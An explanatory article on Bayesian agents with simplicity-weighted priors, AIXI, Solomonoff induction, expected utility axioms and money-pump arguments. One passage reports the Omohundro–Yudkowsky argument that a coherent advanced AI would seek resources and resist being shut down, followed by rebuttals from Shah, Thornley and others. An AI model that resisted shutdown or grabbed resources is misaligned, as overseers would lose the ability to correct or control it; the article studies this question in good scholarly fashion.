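# Bayesian agents with simplicity-weighted priors and expected utility as a model of machine intelligence

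## The learning rule, the decision rule and the terms used

A Bayesian agent with a simplicity-weighted prior is an idealised model of an intelligent machine. It combines a learning rule with a decision rule. Under the learning rule, the machine starts with more confidence in simple explanations of what it might observe than in complicated ones, and it revises that confidence using Bayes' rule, a theorem about probabilities. Under the decision rule, it takes the available action with the highest expected utility, which is roughly the best average result by its own measure of value. The best-known version is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000.

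No computer can carry out the model's calculations in full, and the neural networks behind current AI systems did not come mainly from this theory. But *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter, still treats AIXI as the best understood upper limit on machine intelligence. Economists, statisticians and philosophers of science also use much the same pair of rules.

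### Learning from evidence

A hypothesis, in this model, is a complete rule that assigns probabilities to what the agent will observe. Before any evidence arrives, each hypothesis H has a prior probability, P(H). The probability that H gives to the evidence E is the likelihood, P(E | H), where the upright bar means "given". Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the probability of H once the agent has taken the evidence into account:

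P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The denominator, P(E), is the sum of likelihood times prior over all the hypotheses. Dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to 1.

Suppose a device prints a string of 0s and 1s, and an observer has four hypotheses about it, with priors picked here for illustration. The device prints 1, 1, 1.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
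|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 32/64 | 0.78 |
| 1 and 0 in turn | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A fair coin decides each symbol | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/64 | 0.02 |
| Three 1s, then 0 for ever | 1/8 | 1 | 8/64 | 0.20 |

The products add up to 41/64, and dividing each product by that total gives the posteriors in the last column. The observer forecasts the fourth symbol by averaging all the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their posteriors. This average is called the mixture, and here it assigns a probability of about 0.79 to a 1.

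The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the update in two steps. The learner sets the probability of every possibility that the evidence contradicts to zero, then multiplies the remaining probabilities by a common factor so that they sum to 1 again. Using a common factor preserves the ratios between them. "Always 1" was four times as probable as "three 1s, then 0 for ever" before the evidence, and it still is afterwards, because the evidence had probability 1 under both hypotheses.

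The prediction therefore depends heavily on the prior. If the observer's two priors had been swapped, the same three symbols and the same rule would have put the chance of another 1 at about 0.21. A longer run of 1s would not remove this dependence in general, because for every run there is some hypothesis under which it is about to end. In the encyclopedia's example, an observer on a field trip sees a hundred ravens, all of them black. Whether the observer should then be more confident that the next raven will be black depends on the prior as well as Bayes' rule. Weighting hypotheses by simplicity is one way to choose the prior. In the formal versions of the model, a hypothesis loses half its weight for each extra bit in the shortest computer program that expresses it.

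In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2014) uses sand on a large sheet of paper to illustrate how an "optimal Bayesian agent" assigns and updates probabilities. Each patch of the paper represents a possible world, a maximally specific way that everything could turn out, and simpler worlds have larger patches. The sand starts at an even thickness, so a simpler world holds more of it only because its patch is larger. When an observation rules out some worlds, the agent takes the sand off their patches and spreads it evenly over the remaining ones, so the total never changes. The probability of a claim is the share of the sand that lies on the worlds where the claim is true.

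Bostrom's worlds are deterministic and the fair coin in the table is random, but the two descriptions are equivalent. One can treat the coin hypothesis as eight worlds, one for each possible string of three symbols, with 1/64 of the sand on each. Seeing 1, 1, 1 removes the sand from seven of them and leaves 1/64, the entry in the table.

### Choosing an action

A learner of this kind never does anything. The sand gives the probability of each world and no reason to bring about one world sooner than another, so two agents could share every belief and have no action in common. To turn the learner into an agent, Bostrom adds a utility function, which attaches a number to each possible world according to how much the agent values it, and a decision rule: at each step, take the action whose expected utility is highest. For an action a with possible outcomes o,

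EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

where Σ means a sum over all the outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates it with a walker who thinks rain 60% likely. Staying dry but carrying an umbrella has utility 5, getting wet 0, and walking dry and unencumbered 10. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather; leaving it is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. The walker takes it. If a new forecast then brings the chance of rain below one half, leaving it comes out ahead, and this is how the learning rule gets its grip on behaviour.

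The encyclopedia then changes the utilities to 4, 2 and 8. The walker ranks the three outcomes as before and has the same beliefs about the weather, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4.4, compared with 4 for taking it. A utility function therefore has to represent how much better one outcome is than another, as well as which is better. Its zero point and unit are arbitrary, because multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, never changes a choice.

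Decision theorists disagree about what P(o | a) should mean. Bostrom's agent treats its own action as evidence and works out what it would believe if it observed that it had just acted. Philosophers call this evidential decision theory. The standard challenge to it is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick discussed in 1969. A predictor who is right nine times in ten offers someone a closed box and an open box holding $1,000. She has put $1 million in the closed box if she predicted that the chooser would take it alone, and nothing if she predicted that the chooser would take both. If the choice counts as evidence of her prediction, and a dollar counts as one unit of utility, taking the closed box alone has an expected value of about $900,000 and taking both about $101,000. Causal decision theorists answer that the contents of the closed box are already fixed, so taking both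 adds $1,000 either way. The two methods agree in the umbrella example because the walker's decision carries no information about the weather.

### The loop of action and observation

The umbrella example involves a single choice, but a machine at work makes a series of choices and learns in between. Ortega (2010), in *A Unified Framework for Resource-Bounded Autonomous Agents Interacting with Unknown Environments*, sets out the usual scheme, in which time runs in cycles. In each cycle the agent issues an action, with probabilities that may depend on everything that has happened so far. The environment, meaning whatever the agent interacts with, responds with an observation, whose probabilities may depend on the whole past and on the action just taken. The sequence of actions and observations up to any point is called the history.

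A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for every possible history. An environment is the matching rule for observations. Multiplying the two sets of probabilities step by step gives the probability of any complete history, which is enough to describe how a particular agent and environment interact. The scheme is symmetrical, so when two chess programs play, each is the other's environment. It is also somewhat simplified, because it assumes strict turns and, in Ortega's treatment, a finite list of possible actions and observations.

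The agent does not know which environment it is in, so its hypotheses are now candidate environments. These assign probabilities to observations given actions, but not to the actions, so the agent no longer counts its own choice as evidence about the environment. Bayes' rule works as before. The resulting decision rule, which *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) uses to define AIXI, is to average all the candidate environments by their weights into one mixture environment and follow the policy that does best in it. The best policy is usually the one with the highest expected sum of rewards, which are numbers that arrive along with the observations. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) drops the rewards and assigns a utility directly to each history.

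When an agent plans a series of choices, it can use what it learns from one choice to improve later ones. Suppose one lever yields 5 at every pull, while a second yields either 10 every time or nothing every time, and the agent puts the chance of the good case at 0.4. With one pull left, the expected values are 5 and 4, so the agent pulls the safe lever. With two pulls left, it can try the uncertain lever and switch to the safe one if it gets nothing. That plan has an expected value of 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 5 = 11, against 10 for two safe pulls. Genewein and colleagues stress that the agent explores when it expects the information to increase its total reward, without a separate bonus for novelty, and stops exploring once it is sure enough.

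But the agent uses its own beliefs to judge what is worth exploring. In the lever example, with n pulls to come, trying the doubtful lever is worthwhile only if its chance of being the good one exceeds 1/(n + 1). An agent that has two pulls and starts by giving the doubtful lever a 0.3 chance will choose the safe lever both times, and will never learn whether the doubtful lever was the good one. This results from its prior and the length of the future it cares about, not from a mistake in reasoning.

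### A standard, a prediction and a design

Bostrom gives a simple argument that nobody could build his agent. Its hypotheses include worlds that consist of one computer monitor floating in an endless vacuum, with 1,000 × 1,000 pixels, each permanently on or off. There are 2 to the power of 1,000,000 such worlds, which is more than all the computations that will ever take place in the observable universe. The agent could not even list these worlds, which are a tiny fraction of its hypotheses. People have still used the model in three quite different ways, and evidence against one of them may not count against the others.

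Bostrom treats the model as a standard for judging the rough methods that real machines use. Ortega likewise speaks of a "gold standard" set by the theory, though he adds that researchers had not agreed on how to compare the approximations with one another. The model can serve this purpose even if no real system meets the standard. Humans do not meet it. *Bounded Rationality*, a chapter of course notes on decision theory, points out that an ideal Bayesian agent would still know what it had for dinner on every day of its life. Critics think that a standard so far out of reach is the wrong one. Among other things, it requires certainty about every logical truth, including those that nobody has yet worked out. Bayesians have replied that an unattainable ideal can still be worth approaching, and that theorists can relax the idealisation a step at a time, as scientists do with their own idealisations.

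A more awkward difficulty for machines, which *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out, is that the ideal policy maximises expected reward without taking the agent's own computation into account, even though an environment with a very short description may take an enormous amount of computation to predict. A program that finds a decent move in a second falls short of the ideal but may still be the better program to use. The standard identifies the best action given the evidence, but not how much computation finding that action is worth.

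A bolder use of the model is to predict that sufficiently advanced systems will behave much like expected-utility maximisers, so that one can reason about them before they exist. This assumes that whatever makes systems more capable also pushes them towards the ideal, and the evidence from people is discouraging. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that expected utility theory makes faulty predictions about human decisions in many real situations, while leaving open whether people ought to follow the theory.

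In the umbrella example, the theory predicts that the walker takes the umbrella under one set of utilities and leaves it under another, so someone who knows nothing about an agent's utilities can predict very little. *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft on what a superintelligent machine would choose, addresses this by assuming that the machine's desires are drawn at random from the space of all possible desires. It then examines whether rationality alone would still make some choices more likely than others. Whether real systems have utilities at all is a separate question, and knowing a system's policy is not enough to answer it. In Ortega's account, a complete list of what a system would do in every situation still does not explain what the system is trying to accomplish.

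The model can also serve as a design to approximate. Bostrom describes artificial intelligence as a search for shortcuts to the Bayesian ideal, which give up some optimality or generality but still perform well in the domains of interest. Ortega, initially an admirer of Hutter's theory, found the results disappointing in 2010 because the approximations of the day worked only in narrow domains or, where they aimed at generality, on toy problems. Work on such designs continues. *A Model-Free Universal AI* proposes an agent that uses Bayesian methods to predict its future returns directly, without modelling its environment. These returns are the total reward that would follow each action.

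Genewein and colleagues see a looser route to the same design in current practice. Training a very large network to predict text can count as a bounded approximation to the learning rule, and under the theory, the next step would be to add explicit search and planning. They consider it an open question how far today's AI agents, which use planning software and are further trained on rewards, already amount to this combination.

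## Why beliefs should be probabilities and choices should maximise expected utility, 1926 to 1954

Between 1926 and 1954, a handful of mathematicians, economists and philosophers worked out the main arguments that an agent's beliefs should be probabilities and that it should choose the action with the highest expected utility. They started from modest requirements, such as that an agent should not accept bets on which it is certain to lose, and derived the probabilities and utilities from those.

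### Bets and degrees of belief

In *Truth and probability*, written in 1926, Ramsey (1931) measured a person's degree of belief, or credence, by the odds at which that person would bet. Someone who is 60% confident of rain should regard 0.60 as a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains. An agent with a credence of 0.6 in rain and also 0.6 in no rain would pay 0.60 for a ticket on each, 1.20 in all. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the agent gets back 1 and loses 0.20 whether or not it rains. If both credences were 0.4, a bookmaker could buy the two tickets from the agent for 0.80 and collect 1. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Ramsey's phrase, quoted in the essay *The Next Swan*, was "a book made against him by a cunning better".

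Ramsey mentioned this result without proving it. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who did not know of Ramsey's work, proved in the 1930s that an agent whose prices break the laws of probability is open to a sure loss. The converse, that an agent whose prices obey those laws is safe from a sure loss, is easier to show. If the prices are probabilities, every ticket has an expected gain of zero under those probabilities, and so does any finite collection of tickets. A collection whose expected gain is zero cannot lose in every case.

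Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, extends the method to conditional probability, on which Bayes' rule rests. Suppose an agent prices a ticket that pays 1 if there is rain at 0.60. It prices a second ticket, which pays 1 if there is wind, at 0.70, with the price refunded if there is no rain. It prices a third, which pays 1 only if there is both rain and wind, at 0.20. A bookmaker can then sell the agent ten of each of the first two tickets and buy ten of the third from it. The bookmaker gains 4 if there is no rain, and 1 if there is rain, with or without wind. The only safe price for the third ticket is 0.42, the product of the other two prices. So P(rain and wind) must equal P(rain) × P(wind | rain). It must also equal P(wind) × P(rain | wind), and setting the two products equal gives Bayes' rule.

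That argument covers prices the agent sets in advance, but not how the agent should change its beliefs after seeing rain. Suppose it corrects the third price to 0.42 but plans to put the chance of wind at 0.50 instead of 0.70 if it sees rain. A bookmaker who knows this sells the agent the refundable wind ticket for 0.70 and, for 0.06, a ticket that pays 0.10 if it rains. If it stays dry, the bookmaker refunds the 0.70 and keeps the 0.06. If it rains, the bookmaker buys the wind ticket back for 0.50, pays out 0.10 on the other, and is 0.16 ahead. The agent can avoid such losses only by planning to update by Bayes' rule.

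These arguments assume that the agent buys and sells at the same price and values each unit of money equally. Yudkowsky grants that no sensible bookmaker would trade on such terms, and treats the Dutch book as shorthand for a longer argument in which the agent merely prefers more of a good to less. Ramsey's fuller argument does not need money. He stated axioms for a person's preferences among outcomes and gambles, and built a scale of utility using a proposition that the person treats as having a fifty-fifty chance of being true. The person's credences can then be calculated from their choices. Someone who is indifferent between a certain outcome worth 5 and a gamble worth 10 if it rains and 0 if not has a credence in rain of (5 − 0)/(10 − 0), or 0.5. Ramsey proved that credences defined in this way obey the laws of probability.

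In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox derived the same laws of probability without using bets or preferences. He assumed that a degree of belief is a single real number, that belief in "A and B" depends only on belief in A and belief in B given A, and that belief in "not A" depends only on belief in A. With some further smoothness conditions, he showed that one can rescale any such system into ordinary probabilities. Critics who think some beliefs are too vague for a single number will reject the first assumption. Ramsey's axioms include a similar assumption, that a person can compare any two gambles.

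### Preferences among gambles

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern took the probabilities as given and turned to choice in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), adding a full proof in the edition of 1947. A lottery, in their sense, is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. They placed four conditions on an agent's preferences among lotteries:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
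- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture of them is worse.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance p of X to the same chance of Y, when the remaining 1 − p brings the same Z in both cases.

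An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The proof assigns utility 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. For any outcome o in between, continuity guarantees a probability u(o) such that the agent is indifferent between getting o for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability u(o) and the worst otherwise. Independence allows each outcome in a lottery to be replaced by its equivalent gamble. The lottery then reduces to a single gamble that gives the best outcome with probability Σ P(o) × u(o) and the worst otherwise. This sum is the lottery's expected utility, and the agent prefers the lottery for which it is larger.

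This gives the numbers in the umbrella example a meaning. The walker with utilities of 10, 5 and 0 would give up the umbrella only for a chance of staying dry greater than 1/2. With utilities of 8, 4 and 2, the threshold is 1/3. The choice changed because the 40% chance of dry weather lay between the two thresholds.

Money-pump arguments are meant to give a reason to obey the axioms, which the theorem itself does not provide. Yudkowsky imagines someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Holding a slice of mushroom, this person pays a penny to swap it for pineapple, then swaps for onion and then for mushroom, both for free. The person has mushroom again but one penny less. This is called following a dominated strategy, one that is worse than some alternative in at least one respect and better in none.

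To argue for the independence axiom, Yudkowsky adapts a puzzle by the French economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, yet they prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair halves every chance in the first, so no utility function fits both choices. Suppose a switch selects between the certain million and the 90% gamble, and a coin toss will decide whether the person plays. Before the toss, the person faces the second pair and pays a penny to move the switch from the million to the gamble. If the toss lets the person play, they face the first pair and pay another penny to move the switch back.

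This exploits only an agent that reconsiders after the toss. An agent that chooses a complete plan at the start and follows it pays one penny, for a gamble it still wants. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) therefore denies that dropping the independence axiom makes an agent exploitable.

Continuity has the weakest support of the four axioms. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, finds compelling pumps for the other three but not for this one. An agent that breaks it might pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of some disaster, and the same penny to remove a 0.01% risk or any smaller one. The philosopher Adam Bales points out, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), that this is not a guaranteed loss, because the penny does buy a little safety.

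### Savage and Wald

Few agents are given the probabilities they need. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage derived probabilities and utilities together, from preferences alone. His agent chooses among acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. If the agent would rather bet on rain tomorrow than on a certain train being late, with the same prize for either bet, it treats rain as more probable.

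Savage's axioms make these comparisons consistent. The ordering of events by probability must not depend on which prize is at stake. If two acts have the same outcome in some states, those states must not affect the choice between them, a condition that serves the same purpose as the independence axiom. Another axiom lets one divide the states into events as improbable as one likes, such as long runs of coin tosses. Comparing rain with these events gives it a numerical probability. Acts can then be treated as lotteries, and the utilities follow much as before. The probabilities are unique, and so are the utilities, apart from their zero point and unit. Ortega builds his account of the classical agent on these axioms.

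The fine division requires infinitely many states, and Savage let every set of states count as an event. *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* shows that an agent that obeys all of Savage's axioms can then be indifferent between two acts even though one is better in every state. If the states are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, each state must have probability zero. Suppose one act beats the other by 1 unit of utility in state 1, 1/2 in state 2, 1/3 in state 3, and so on. The first n states together have probability zero and every later gain is smaller than 1/n, so the expected gain is less than 1/n for every n and must be zero. The usual repair is to require that probabilities add up over infinitely many separate events as they do over finitely many, but then some sets of states no longer count as events.

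In the 1940s, Abraham Wald approached the subject from statistics, asking which policies for acting on observations no other policy dominates. Suppose policy A earns 10 in one state of the world and 0 in another, policy B earns 0 and 10, and policy C earns 4 in both. Tossing a coin between A and B earns 5 on average in each state, more than C earns in either, so C is dominated. No Bayesian would choose C, because for any prior over the two states, A or B has an expected payoff of at least 5.

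Wald's complete class theorem shows that, when there are finitely many states, every undominated policy has the highest expected payoff under some prior. Conversely, a policy that is best under a prior that gives every state some weight is never dominated. Yudkowsky considers this theorem the real argument for expected utility, though he admits that he cannot reduce it to a simple demonstration. The theorem assumes that the agent already has a payoff for every action in every state, and adds only the prior.

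### What the theorems leave open

The theorems require an agent to have a prior but don't specify which one. In the earlier example of a device that has printed 1, 1, 1, an observer who was 99% sure from the start that a 0 would follow gives a bookmaker no sure profit. The case for favouring simple hypotheses therefore needs a separate argument. The theorems don't specify what to value either. Yudkowsky's pizza eater can rank the three toppings in any of six orders and be safe from the money pump.

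A deeper gap is that whether a set of choices is inconsistent depends on how the outcomes are described. Bales gives the case of an agent that pays a penny to turn an apple into a banana, another to turn the banana into a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. The agent seems to have lost three pennies for nothing. But it may value a banana at time 1 above an apple at time 1, a carrot at time 2 above a banana at time 2, and an apple at time 3 above a carrot at time 3, in which case it got what it wanted at every step.

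Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), gives the construction in full generality. Take any policy whatever. For a history h and an action a, let

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The policy maximises this function. So if utility can be assigned to whole histories, a robot that only twitches is an expected-utility maximiser, and so is the person with the pizza.

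### The argument about advanced AI

Shah was answering an argument about machines that began with the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In 2007 and 2008 Omohundro proposed that a self-improving AI would rid itself of "vulnerabilities", by which he meant preferences that lead it to lose resources for no benefit, and that only an expected-utility maximiser has none. Yudkowsky developed the idea. In one of his examples, a hospital administrator wants only to save as many lives as possible. If he pays $1 million for a transplant that saves one life and turns down $10,000 of hygiene training that would save a hundred, he could save more lives by moving the money. Once no such improvement remains, he behaves roughly as though a life had a fixed price in dollars, even if he never thinks of one. Yudkowsky argues by the same reasoning that a machine whose mistakes are too subtle for people to see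 will look to them like an expected-utility maximiser. Writers in this tradition usually infer that such a machine would seek resources and resist being shut down.

Shah objects that the last inference does not follow. If every behaviour maximises some utility function, learning that an AI maximises one does not rule out any behaviour. The twitching robot, for example, seeks no resources. Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, broadly agreed with Shah but thought the issue was more complex than Shah had presented it.

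In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez accepts the construction but argues that what matters is whether it is useful to model a system as a maximiser, and that a system for which it is useful will seem goal-directed. This is a good reply, because Shah's function is useless for prediction. One has to know the entire policy before one can write the function down. But the reply changes the claim to one about systems with a compact utility function, and no coherence theorem shows that an advanced AI will be one of them.

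One can also restrict what the agent may value, so that consistency rules out some behaviour. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) considers a deterministic process in which the agent values only the state at some final time. If a system steers to X from one starting point when it could have reached Y, and to Y from another when it could have reached X, it cannot be following any strict ranking of the two.

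Defenders of the original argument say that training imposes a restriction of this kind, since a process that grades later results will penalise an AI for repeatedly returning to where it started. This is a plausible reason to expect AI systems to care about outcomes, but it rests on a claim about training. Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that there is pressure in that direction, but no guarantee. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* adds that the pressure may be weak, and that it acts only on things that already have preferences.

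### Whether incomplete preferences are exploitable

The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes an earlier step. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he examines the results cited as proof that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk pursuing a dominated strategy, and finds that none proves it. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage are not about dominated strategies. Dutch books and Cox's theorem constrain beliefs but not preferences. Wald's theorem concerns dominated policies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

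Thornley doubts the completeness axiom. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may prefer neither. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg and the dollar. If they still have no preference, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, which completeness forbids.

A money pump can exploit such gaps. The agent starts with the egg and a dollar. It has no preference between that and the album, so it may swap. It also has no preference between the album and the egg alone, so it may swap again, which leaves it a dollar poorer. Thornley answers that the agent's preferences permit each swap but require neither. The agent can adopt a policy of never taking an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Under this policy, once it has traded the egg and the dollar for the album, it keeps the album. It loses nothing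 by refusing the second swap, because it does not prefer the egg to the album. Thornley proves that the policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from the last of them.

This agent's record of what it has turned down gives it a reason to refuse a trade that would complete the cycle. Some critics respond that an agent with no preference has no reason to object, so an exploiter could fill each gap in its preferences in whichever direction completes the cycle. That would be true if the agent had no memory or habitually judged every trade in isolation, and it could then be money-pumped.

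The policy does not make the agent a maximiser of utility over the items. A maximiser would make the first swap only if the album were worth at least as much to it as the egg with the dollar, and so more than the egg alone. If it had started with the album, it would then never take the egg alone, whereas Thornley's agent may. Only a utility function over whole histories fits both cases, and Shah's construction gives such a function for any behaviour. An agent with incomplete preferences can therefore avoid exploitation without maximising expected utility in any informative sense. Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for the other axioms may also fail, because they all assume completeness.

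Shah disputed the title and proved a small coherence theorem in reply. Suppose an agent has a price for moving between any two situations, positive if it would pay and negative if it would want payment, and no round trip ever costs it money overall. If it would pay to go from the first situation to the second, and from the second to the third, it must demand payment to return to the first. Thornley accepted the proof, but noted that it rules out only cycles, which is much less than expected utility requires. Shah agreed that giving the agent a price for every pair assumes completeness. By the end, they largely agreed on the substance. Shah holds that a case for AI risk also needs a reason to expect goal-directed AI, and that there are plausible reasons that don't depend on coherence.

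### Whether an AI would avoid exploitation

Bales suspects that the money-pump argument for completeness does work if the aim is only to model how an AI behaves, but he doubts that a capable AI would make itself immune to money pumps. Company boards face fierce competition and still decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences even when every member is consistent. For example, Alice and Bob may prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol may prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice may prefer Z to X. Either the cycles do little harm or the benefits of voting outweigh the harm.

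A money pump can harm an agent only if someone knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and controls the right goods. Such a person could often use fraud or threats instead, and the axioms do not protect against those. Making preferences consistent also takes effort that the agent could put into something else, such as understanding the stock market, and exact maximisation would require computation as well.

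An AI that designs its own successor may even have a reason to pass on cyclic preferences. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a consistent successor must lack one of these preferences. If the successor prefers A to C, for example, it will pay to trade C for A, even though the designer prefers C.

Bales still thinks it is defensible to claim that the work of making an AI competent will tend to push it towards expected-utility maximisation, mainly in situations that it meets often or where exploitation is a real danger. Predicting what the AI will do also requires some knowledge of its utility function. He suggests that this could come from studying current techniques, if advanced AI descends from them, and from assuming that successful agents tend to have simple utility functions. Researchers have since begun to test how closely language models' preferences fit the axioms.

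## A prior that favours short programs, 1960 to 1978

The coherence theorems require an agent to have a prior but leave the choice of prior open. In November 1960 Ray Solomonoff circulated a report that proposed a single prior for every prediction problem. This prior gives a sequence of observations a high probability if a short computer program prints it. By 1978 he had proved that a predictor with such a prior will learn any pattern that a program can generate, and that its total error while learning is bounded.

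Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, describe an early exchange at Dartmouth College in 1956, at the summer meeting that gave artificial intelligence its name. The computer scientist John McCarthy thought that any mathematical problem could be restated as a search for an input that makes a given machine produce a desired output. Solomonoff suggested that predicting how a sequence continues was not a problem of this kind. McCarthy replied that people who saw a machine print the known part of the sequence and carry on would surely accept what it printed next as a reasonable guess. They got no further that summer. But infinitely many machines print the known part, and they continue it in different ways. Solomonoff eventually used all of them, giving more weight to those with shorter programs.

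### From programs to probabilities

A universal machine is a computer that can run any program, including one that imitates another computer. Given an interpreter for some machine T, followed by a program written for T, it prints what T would print. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces or describes it on a fixed universal machine. A string of a million 1s has a very low K, because a short loop prints it. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a K of about a million, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov arrived at this measure independently a few years after Solomonoff, who had needed it only as a step towards his prior.

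Solomonoff's report gave a sequence the weight 2^−n if its shortest description was n bits long. But there are 2^n binary strings of length n, so if every string counts as a program, the programs of each length have a total weight of 1, and all programs together have an infinite weight. Solomonoff at first shrank the weights of longer strings a little further to make the sum converge. A cleaner solution is to use a prefix-free set of programs, in which no program is the beginning of another, so if 10 is a program, 101 and 1001 are not.

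To see why the weights now add up to at most 1, suppose coin tosses supply the machine's input bits. The probability that the tosses begin with a particular n-bit program is 2^−n. They cannot begin with two different programs, because the shorter would then be the beginning of the longer, which the machine's rules exclude. The weights are therefore probabilities of mutually exclusive events, so their sum is at most 1.

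Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, offered four versions of the prior, with few rigorous results and no certainty that all four were equivalent. Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov, supplied the form now in use around 1970. His machine reads its input one bit at a time and cannot take back a symbol that it has printed. The prior probability of a string x is the probability that the machine, fed with coin tosses, prints a sequence that starts with x:

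M(x) = Σ 2^−(length of p)

The sum runs over the programs p that make the machine print x, whatever it prints afterwards. In *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, Solomonoff explains how to avoid counting a program twice, which is to include p only if the machine needs p's last bit to print all of x. Then no program in the sum is the beginning of another. The probability that the next symbol is a 1, given x, is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 means x followed by a 1.

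Every program that prints x adds to M(x), but the short ones account for most of it. If the shortest is 1,000 bits long, M(x) is at least 2^−1000 and, by an inequality that Gács and Vitányi give, at most about 2^−980.

### Why some probability goes missing

M is not quite a probability distribution. Take a toy machine with three programs: 0 makes it print 1s for ever, 11 makes it print 0s for ever, and 10 makes it print a single 1 and then calculate for ever without printing anything else. Then M(1) is 1/2 + 1/4, or 3/4. But M(11) is 1/2 and M(10) is 0, so a quarter of the probability is lost. A probability assignment that can lose probability in this way is called a semimeasure. We can't fix this by removing the programs that stall, because no algorithm can identify all of them. Alan Turing proved this in 1936 for the closely related question of which programs ever halt.

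After a 1, the toy machine's predictions are 2/3 for another 1 and 0 for a 0. An agent that used these numbers as ticket prices would sell both tickets for a total of 2/3 and then have to pay out 1, which is a Dutch book. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, considers two ways to avoid this: rescaling the two predictions at each step so that they add up to 1, as Solomonoff always preferred, or reading the missing third as the probability that the sequence ends there. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, is unconvinced by the second reading because, if binary sequences can represent any prediction problem, they should also be able to represent the possibility that the data stop. He regards semimeasures mainly as a technical device that makes the mathematics of the next step work.

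### The same prior as a mixture

The prior can also take the form of a Bayesian mixture, like the one in the report's opening example, but with infinitely many hypotheses:

ξ(x) = Σ 2^−K(ν) × ν(x)

Here ν is a hypothesis, ν(x) is the probability it gives to x, and K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that describes ν. The sum covers every semimeasure that a program can approximate from below, by producing estimates that never decrease as they approach the true value. Hutter (2000) notes in *Error Bounds for Universal Solomonoff Sequence Prediction* that the two forms agree up to a constant factor.

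Like Bostrom's deterministic worlds, deterministic programs can represent a fair coin, because a program can use part of its input as a source of randomness. Suppose four bits are enough to tell the machine to copy the rest of its input to its output. The machine then prints 111 when its input is those four bits followed by 111. This input is seven bits long, so it contributes 2^−7, or 1/128, to the probability of 111. The mixture form gives the same result, because the four-bit hypothesis has weight 1/16 and a fair coin gives 111 a probability of 1/8.

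A small example shows how the whole scheme behaves. It uses four hypotheses, with program lengths chosen for illustration.

| Hypothesis | Length in bits | Prior weight | Posterior after 111 | Posterior after 1110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ones | 3 | 1/8 | 16/18 | 0 |
| Fair coin | 4 | 1/16 | 1/18 | 1/3 |
| 10 repeated | 5 | 1/32 | 0 | 0 |
| 1110 repeated | 7 | 1/128 | 1/18 | 2/3 |

The prior weights add up to 29/128. The rest would go to other programs, and Bayes' rule rescales the total anyway. After 111, the products of prior and likelihood are 16/128, 1/128, 0 and 1/128, which give the posteriors in the fourth column. The next symbol is a 1 with probability 1 under "all ones" and 1/2 under the coin, so the mixture gives it 16/18 + 1/36, or 11/12. If the next symbol is a 0, the posterior of "all ones" falls to zero. The longest program in the table, "1110 repeated", then becomes the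 most probable, because it gave 1110 a probability of 1 and the coin gave it only 1/16.

Bayes' rule preserves the odds between hypotheses that predicted the evidence equally well, so those odds depend only on program length. After observing 111, "all ones" is still 16 times as probable as "1110 repeated", because its program is four bits shorter.

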